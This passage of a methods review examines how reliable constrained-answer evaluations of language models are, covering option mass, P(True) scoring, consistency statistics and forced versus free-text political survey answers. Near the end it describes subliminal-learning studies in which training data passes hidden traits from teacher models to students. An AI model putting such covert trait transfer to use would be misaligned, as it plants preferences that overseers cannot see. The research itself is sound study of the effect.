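High option mass shows that the model is about to give one of the permitted answers, but the answer could still be worthless. Guo and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against whether the reader answered correctly. They used the AUC, the chance that a question the reader got right had a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

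| Model | AUC, no stem | AUC, stem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.486 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.496 | 0.574 |
| Average of the three | 0.493 | 0.615 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.523 | 0.604 |

The stem improved the ranking from useless to weak. The average gain for the Qwen3 models is larger than chance would explain, but the gain for Qwen3-14B alone is not. The forecasts were also poor as probabilities. Their average squared error was 0.254 for the Qwen3 models, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

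The stem's wording mattered little, since "Number:" worked about as well. Deleting the quoted instruction raised the Qwen3 models' option mass as much as the stem did, but across all four models the forecasts ranked the readers' answers less well.

Forecasts read from the models' written replies had an average AUC of 0.536 across all four models, compared with 0.613 for forecasts read from the probabilities after the stem. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of the 240 passages, so its written forecasts could hardly separate easy questions from hard ones. The probabilities after the stem still showed small differences between passages that would all have received the same written number. Because of this advantage, the advice to always look at the text does not hold in every case.

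### Asking a model whether its answer is true

P(True) is a way to measure a model's confidence in its own answer. The model first answers a question. Researchers then give it the question and its answer in a second prompt and ask whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". The probability the model assigns to "True" is the confidence score. lm-polygraph, a software library researchers use to compare measures of uncertainty, includes this method in 23 of its 30 ready-made test configurations.

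Guo and colleagues found that the library reads the probability of "True" at a point where the Qwen3 models were about to write something else. On MMLU, the models were mostly about to answer the quoted question with a letter, and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, they were about to write the label "(A" or "(B". The median option mass of "True" and "False" was below one part in ten million on both tests. The next table shows how well five versions of the score separated the models' right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC averaged over three Qwen3 models, with 500 questions per test.

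| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" (the library's method) | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| The same, with the quoted instruction deleted | 0.587 | 0.731 |
| "True" as a share of "True" and "False" | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "(A" as a share of "(A" and "(B" | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| "A" as a share of "A" and "B", after an answer stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

The library's method was no better than chance on MMLU and slightly worse than chance on TriviaQA. After the stem, the same models gave better confidence scores on TriviaQA than any of the library's 14 methods that need only a single answer. The best of those 14 methods reached 0.815.

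Renormalising worked about as well as the stem, even though the model was almost certain not to write "True" or "False". The following invented figures show how this is possible.

| Model's answer | "True", parts per trillion | "False", parts per trillion | Share for "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Wrong | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The raw probability of "True" is higher for the wrong answer because both "True" and "False" are more probable for that answer. Dividing by their total probability removes that difference and ranks the right answer first. Something similar happened with Qwen3-4B on MMLU, where this total tended to be lower when the model's answer was right.

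### The limits of option mass as a warning

The forecasts and the P(True) scores both had extremely low option mass. Renormalising made the P(True) scores useful but left the forecasts at chance level, so an evaluator could not have known from option mass alone which of the two to trust. Low option mass is a reason to check a score against what it should predict, which is the only way to find out whether the score works. Llama-3-8B is another exception, because neither renormalising nor the stem beat the library's original method, which scored 0.659 on MMLU.

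High option mass can also mislead if the options start with the same token. One published prompt for rating summaries on a scale from 1 to 5 ends without a space. When Guo and colleagues added a space before each permitted number, Qwen3-4B's option mass rose from 0.001% to 99.4%. But all five options then started with the same space token, so every summary got the same score.

A model can answer the wrong question even when the evaluator reads its written reply. OpenCompass, a collection of tests, has 27 configurations in which a judge model sees a multiple-choice question with lettered options and a proposed answer, and must reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. If the proposed answer is wrong and the right option is A, a judge that answers the question instead of grading the proposed answer will reply "A" and appear to approve the wrong answer. Guo and colleagues tested this with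 Llama-3-8B as the judge on 500 question-answer pairs. It gave the wrong verdict 44 times when the right option had the same letter as the wrong verdict, and once when they reordered the options so that the letters differed.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with up to 14 billion parameters and from one main forecasting prompt. The P(True) problem also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which assigned almost no probability to "True" or "False".

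### Questions without a list of options

Evaluators can also read probabilities for an open-ended question if they can list every valid answer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this for prompts asking for a random whole number from 1 to an upper limit between 5 and 100. The first token's probability is not enough, because a reply that starts with "1" could be 1 or 17. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of all its tokens by the probability that the model then stops, and added the results for the versions with and without a leading space.

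Ansari calls the total probability of all valid numbers the valid mass. It is stricter than option mass because it counts only complete answers. With its default settings, Qwen3-0.6B gave a probability of 99.97% to the marker that opens its written reasoning, which left almost no probability for any number. Ansari switched the reasoning off and excluded results from the main analysis if the valid mass was below 10%. Starting the reply with "Answer:" did not always help, because Mistral-7B then almost never stopped after a bare number.

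The calculation closely matched real replies in the one case Ansari checked. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, Qwen3-0.6B gave a valid bare answer in 14.4% of 5,000 replies, compared with a predicted 15.0%.

These probabilities also help explain why tuned models so often give the same answer. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that Ansari could compare, the tuned model's probabilities were further from even. The base version of Gemma-3-4B gave 17 a probability of about 3%, close to an even share among 30 numbers, while the tuned version gave it more than 99.9%. Ansari calculated these figures before any sampling, so the concentration must come from the model and not from how the software picks tokens.

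All these methods need access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* left GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of its comparison for this reason. Evaluators can instead estimate the probabilities by repeating a request many times, but they can easily miss rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 replies.

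## Whether a stable one-word answer is a reliable measurement

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model favours higher taxes on the rich. The evaluator asks it to reply "agree" or "disagree", tries ten wordings and gets "agree" every time. To conclude that the model favours higher taxes, the evaluator has to accept four claims:

1. The model obeyed the format, so the word is its answer to the question.
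2. The answer stays the same when the evaluator rewords or reorders the question.
3. It stays the same because of a disposition in the model, and not because the format favours that answer.
4. The disposition also affects what the model does outside the test.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false.

### Valid answers and missing ones

A high rate of valid answers can come from the model, from a forceful prompt or from the software. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by giving ten tuned models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. When the prompt listed the options but did not insist on one, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never chose any. Llama-2-7B chose one for only about four statements (6.5%). Even the most compliant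 model, a version of Mistral-7B, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements.

The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. Only 6 were refusals, while 63 argued for both sides. An evaluator who discards invalid replies would therefore lose many balanced answers and might estimate a model's political position from only a few statements.

Ten of the twelve earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used prompts meant to force the model to choose an answer. The team tried four such prompts, the strongest of which included a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Under that prompt, one Mistral model always complied, while the GPT-4 models almost never did. The Llama-2 models obeyed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt added threats. Constrained decoding would make every model score 100%, so the score would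 not measure how willing a model was to choose.

### Measuring consistency

The second claim is about consistency, which evaluators can measure in several ways. The invented example below shows two models' answers to four yes-or-no questions, each asked in three wordings.

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| 2 | no, no, no | yes, yes, yes |
| 3 | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, no |
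| 4 | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |

One measure is entropy, the quantity behind the branching factor, calculated here with base-2 logarithms from the share of replies that give each answer. For question 3, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so

entropy = −(2/3 × log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 × log₂ 1/3) = 0.92 bits

It is 0 for the other questions, and both models average 0.23 bits.

Fleiss's kappa also takes into account how much agreement chance would produce:

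κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. It is 1 for three of the questions and 1/3 for question 3, so both models average 5/6. Model A said "yes" 8 times out of 12, so the probability that two of its answers picked at random would match, called chance agreement, is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Its kappa is (5/6 − 5/9) ÷ (1 − 5/9) = 0.625. Model B said "yes" 11 times out of 12, which raises chance agreement to 85% and lowers kappa to −0.09.

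Model B looks as consistent as Model A by entropy, but it answers "yes" to nearly everything, so its answers hardly depend on the question. Its kappa is therefore low, but so would be the kappa of a model that had good reason to answer "yes" each time. Including questions whose right answer is "no" helps to distinguish the two cases. Cohen's kappa makes the same kind of correction for chance agreement between two sets of answers.

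How stable an answer appears depends on what the evaluator changes. Wang and colleagues found that reordering the options changed answers more than typos or swapped words did. The entropy of Llama-2-7B's written answers was 0.40 bits with typos and 0.68 bits with reordering. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), which presents a program for running questionnaires on language models, gives the share of answers that stayed the same after each kind of change.

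| Model | Options reversed | Question paraphrased | "Don't know" option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 16% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 55% | 76% |

Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last in the list as when it came first. An evaluator who reworded the question but kept the options in the same order would not notice this effect.

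### Does instruction tuning make answers more consistent?

Early studies mostly found that instruction tuning makes answers more stable. *Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) compared four sizes of the base model LLaMA with their tuned versions, called Alpaca. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, under 15 different instructions, and could answer only with the permitted labels. Average agreement between instructions, measured by Cohen's kappa, was higher in larger models and in tuned ones. Some instructions that gave similarly high accuracy still led to very different individual answers.

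*Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) compared LLaMA-7B with ten tuned versions of it. On MMLU, the base model's accuracy differed by 1.6 percentage points between the best and worst of three instructions, and the tuned models' by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The results were less clear for paraphrased facts, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". The base model gave the same answer to 81.9% of paraphrases and the tuned models to between 80.5% and 84.8%. Only six of the ten improved by more than 1.4 points, the paper's threshold for a meaningful difference. The paper also used different prompts for the base and tuned models, to suit how each was trained, so some of the improvement may come from the prompts.

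*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) likewise reports that supervised fine-tuning makes models more stable and that larger models are less sensitive to wording.

Tuning can also make a model sensitive to phrases from its training prompts. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) asked three models tuned on the FLAN instructions to answer "without generating unrelated text", a harmless addition to the prompt. They then replaced "text" with words common in the FLAN prompts, such as "questions" or "articles". The average MMLU score of the largest model, FLAN-UL2, fell from 53% to 33%, while the smallest model lost about one point. The study did not test base models, so it cannot show that tuning made the models worse overall. It also required an exact match, so some of the lost points may be correct answers in the wrong form.

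Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured instruction-tuned models before and after training them further to judge whether a passage answers a search query, replying with "exactly one word", either "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". The table shows the standard deviation of the quality of the resulting search rankings, scored from 0 to 1, across ten new wordings of the instruction.

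| Model | Before training | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Training made the two smaller models much more stable. The 8-billion-parameter model was already stable, and its change under either training instruction was not distinguishable from chance, although the difference between the two instructions' effects was distinguishable. Fine-tuning on one task therefore seems to help most when a model starts out unstable.

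### How much of the inconsistency comes from scoring

Some apparent changes of answer are only changes in wording that the scoring program cannot handle. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity to prompt wording reported in earlier research. They tested seven tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and used it to classify whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

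With the usual scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point with the judge. The next table shows how similar the model rankings were across templates, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (four open models) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
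| GPQA Diamond (four open models) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH already had a scoring program that recognised equivalent formulas, so the judge made almost no difference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the rankings remained unstable even with the judge.

The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence about rigid answer matching than they seem, because the usual method there compared the probabilities of the options and ignored the written replies. The improvement may largely reflect a known weakness of using probabilities from tuned models, which can assign almost no total probability to the options. NarrativeQA is a better test of the claim because both methods used the written reply, and it also shows a clear improvement.

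A model's overall accuracy can also stay stable while its individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B answered 14% of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, but the gains and losses cancelled out, so its overall accuracy barely changed. On GPQA Diamond, correctness varied with the template for 48% of the questions. The share of questions with changed answers could be higher, because these figures don't count switches from one wrong answer to another.

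Better matching also cannot help when the replies are already in the right form. In a second experiment by Choi, on product searches, Qwen3-8B gave a valid label 99.8% of the time, but whether further training seemed to do harm still depended on the scoring method, though the differences were small. When Choi scored the written labels, training appeared to make the model more sensitive to wording, with the standard deviation of accuracy rising from 1.2 points to 1.4 or 1.7. When Choi compared the labels' probabilities instead, the standard deviation fell from 1.4 points to 1.2 or stayed at 1.4.

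*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a model used as a judge can change its verdict when its instructions are reworded. *JudgeSense* (2026) adds that a judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Evaluators need to measure this noise by repeating the identical prompt before attributing a changed verdict to rewording. The same applies to any model sampled at a temperature above zero.

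### Which method gives the steadiest survey answers?

Researchers also use models to predict how people would answer surveys. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways to get these answers from ten open models. The study checked 32 million generated responses against four surveys of political attitudes in the United States and Germany.

In their restricted choice method, the model fills in a JSON field and the software permits only the listed options. In another method, the model answers freely, then the same model assigns the reply to an option. To test consistency, the researchers used four versions of the options, written out in full or labelled with letters, each in the original or reversed order. The table shows Fleiss's kappa across those versions for five of the methods.

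| Method | Models with 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, then classification | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Restricted choice | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Restricted choice with a reasoning field | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| First-token scoring after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| First-token scoring | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

In the largest models, restricted choice and free answers were about equally consistent, and both did far better than first-token scoring. In the smallest models, restricted choice had a kappa of only 0.18, so having the software allow only valid options did not make those answers stable.

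Restricted choice was also the best method overall for predicting individual people's answers. Compared with first-token scoring, it raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure that gives every answer option equal weight, by 0.15 for the 2016 US election and by 0.24 and 0.22 for two German elections. On questions about social change, its gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and adding a reasoning field worked better. Asking the model for a probability for each option was the best method overall for predicting the spread of answers within a group, such as women or residents of one state.

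These results do not show that restricted choice is the best way to measure a model's own views. The researchers told the model that it was a political scientist predicting how a described person would respond, and they could check the prediction against what that person said. No such record exists for a model's own opinion. Ahnert and colleagues also point out that perfect consistency is not the goal even in this task, because a short description of a person often leaves their vote uncertain.

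### Forced answers and open answers

An evaluator can test whether the format produces an opinion by asking for the same opinion in another form. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B respond to statements both by choosing one of the four options and by writing free text, such as a blog post giving their opinion. The free-text prompt still told the models to take a clear stance, so the comparison was not just between a forced opinion and a neutral one. GPT-4 classified the texts, and its labels matched human labels on at least 99% of a sample of 200.

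For 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when choosing an option but mostly disagreed in free text, across ten wordings of each prompt. Mistral did the same for 23. Neither model did the reverse for any statement. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so at least one of the formats must have pushed the answers one way. The experiment cannot show which, and the free-text answers also varied with the wording.

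Mistral agreed with one statement under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice prompt and disagreed with it under all ten wordings of the open-ended prompt. Each set of answers would pass a consistency test, but the two sets contradict each other. Rewording a question within one format therefore cannot establish the third claim. The yes-no bias and the effect of JSON on word choice, both described earlier, are other examples of a format producing stable answers.

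Broader conclusions held up better, as both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the test under every wording of the multiple-choice prompt. Their positions still moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test partly by citing David Rozado's research, in which models leaned the same way on several different questionnaires. It adds that open answers would cost too much in a study with millions of replies. This defence is reasonable for claims about a model's general leaning, but not for claims about its view on a particular issue. If the questionnaires all use fixed options, their agreement also cannot rule out an effect of that shared format.

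Later research disagrees about how fixed options change the results. According to the review in *GYROval* (2026), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers looked close to random after correction for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural leanings became stronger without fixed options, and Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent across the two forms. Huang's moral dilemmas also gave a more favourable result, with newer models' free-text decisions correlating well with their ratings. The flips that Röttger and colleagues found come from two models released in 2023, so the rate may be quite different now. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, uses fixed options for easy comparison and open text because it is closer to how people use chatbots.

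### From the test to behaviour

Even when two formats produce the same answer, they measure only a model's statements about itself or an issue, not its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in five tasks. The answers were stable but did not consistently predict the behaviour. Where the two were linked, the link often differed from the one found in people.

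Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of test. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier studies relied on broad personality traits, which have limited power to predict behaviour even in people, and gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. It tests 11 models with more specific questions, asked in the same conversation as the task, across four areas including risk-taking and honesty. A link found this way would not by itself show that the answer predicts behaviour in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may act in line with it.

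A model's views on one topic may not carry over to another either. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind survey-based tests, including that a model that matches a culture's views on a few issues also matches them on others. They found serious limits in the method and showed that an evaluator who picks a narrow set of experiments can give a misleading picture of a model.

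### One-word probes before and after training

Evaluators often care more about whether training changed a model's preference than about the exact preference. They can ask the same one-word question before and after training, and hope that any bias from the format cancels out.

Research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it, works this way. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated and extended an experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a "student" model, identical to the teacher but without the instruction, on 10,000 of them. They also trained a control student on numbers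 from a model with no favourite animal. Then they asked each student for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested student models with 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word" and collected 200 replies to each. The students had been trained on paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Those whose teacher model favored dolphins named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than control students, and the difference for eagles was 11.1 points.

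An output format can favour one answer in both students. For example, asking for one word might multiply the odds of "panda" by four in each. The students can still be compared, but percentages may be misleading.

| | Control student | Trained student | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the format's effect | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 6.3 |
| With the format's effect | 17% | 57% | 40 points | 6.3 |

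The format doubled the difference in percentage points but left the odds ratio unchanged, because it multiplied both students' odds by the same amount. Van der Weijden and colleagues report the logarithm of the odds ratio, which can be huge when the answer was very rare before training, so readers also need the percentages before and after. In one case, training raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's replies that named Donald Trump as its favourite politician from about 0.06% to 78%, an odds ratio in the thousands.

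No calculation of this kind works if training changes how the model responds to the format. The base and control versions of Qwen gave a valid one-word answer to the animal question about 99% of the time. Versions trained on numbers from the animal-loving teachers did so about 50% of the time. Most of their other replies did not answer cleanly, and some expressed the trait in another form. Suppose the control student names pandas in 10% of all its replies and the trained student in 30%, a difference of 20 points. If the evaluator counts only valid answers, the trained student's share doubles to 60% and the difference becomes about 50 points. Neither figure is clearly right, because the true difference depends on what the invalid replies contain.

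Qwen also declined to name a politician less often after this training; before it, about 20% to 25% of replies were refusals. Fewer refusals could make every politician's name more common, but they cannot explain the result for Trump, whose share would have risen by only about 25 points even if every refusal had become "Trump".

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked whether training simply made students more likely to name animals in general. When the teacher and student were the same model, the probability of the teacher's animal rose by between 0.05 and 0.61 in all 16 cases, and no other animal's rose by more than 0.017. The change was much smaller on prompts that had nothing to do with animals.

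In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students learn from a judge's scores, but they also change for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite animal, such as learning the format or moving towards typical answers. To isolate the judge's effect, the study trains two students, each with a judge that favours a different animal, measures how far each student's preference between the two animals moves, and takes half the difference. If the side effects of training move both students 0.3 towards the first animal, and the judges move them 0.5 in opposite directions, the total changes are +0.8 and −0.2. Half the difference is 0.5, which is the judges' effect. This works only if the side effects are the same in both students.

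Comparing a base model with its tuned version rarely meets that condition, because tuning changes how often the model answers at all. Comparisons between different developers' models have a similar weakness. In the WISE tests of reply length, for example, rewording the instruction changed which model did best.

The probe also doesn't settle the fourth claim. If a student names pandas more often, its answers to questions about favourite animals have changed. A separate test is needed to find out whether it would also recommend a panda documentary or write more stories about pandas.

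### What an evaluator should report

To repeat the test, readers need the exact prompt (including the output-format instruction and the order of the options), the model version, the temperature and reasoning settings, and the method of reading the answer. Eight of the twelve studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed did not report their generation settings.

The other details depend on which of the four claims the evaluator wants to make.

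| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| The model obeyed the format | The share of valid answers, refusals and other replies for each model, and whether the software enforced the format |
| The answer is stable | Agreement when the prompt is identical, reworded and reordered, for individual answers as well as the overall score |
| The format did not produce it | Results from at least one other format, preferably free text, with the share of answers that changed |
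| It appears outside the test | Results from a task that resembles the intended use, in a new conversation |
| Training changed it | The same figures for a control model, the percentages behind any odds ratio, and the results for other answers |

Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the conditions of the test. For the tax question, an evaluator might write: "The model chose 'agree' in 94 of 100 one-word replies, across ten wordings and both orders of the options, and refused in the other six. In 100 short essays on the same question, it supported higher taxes in 58, opposed them in 12 and took no side in 30." These invented results would support the claim that the model leans towards higher taxes, but they would also show that the lean looks much stronger in one-word replies than in essays.
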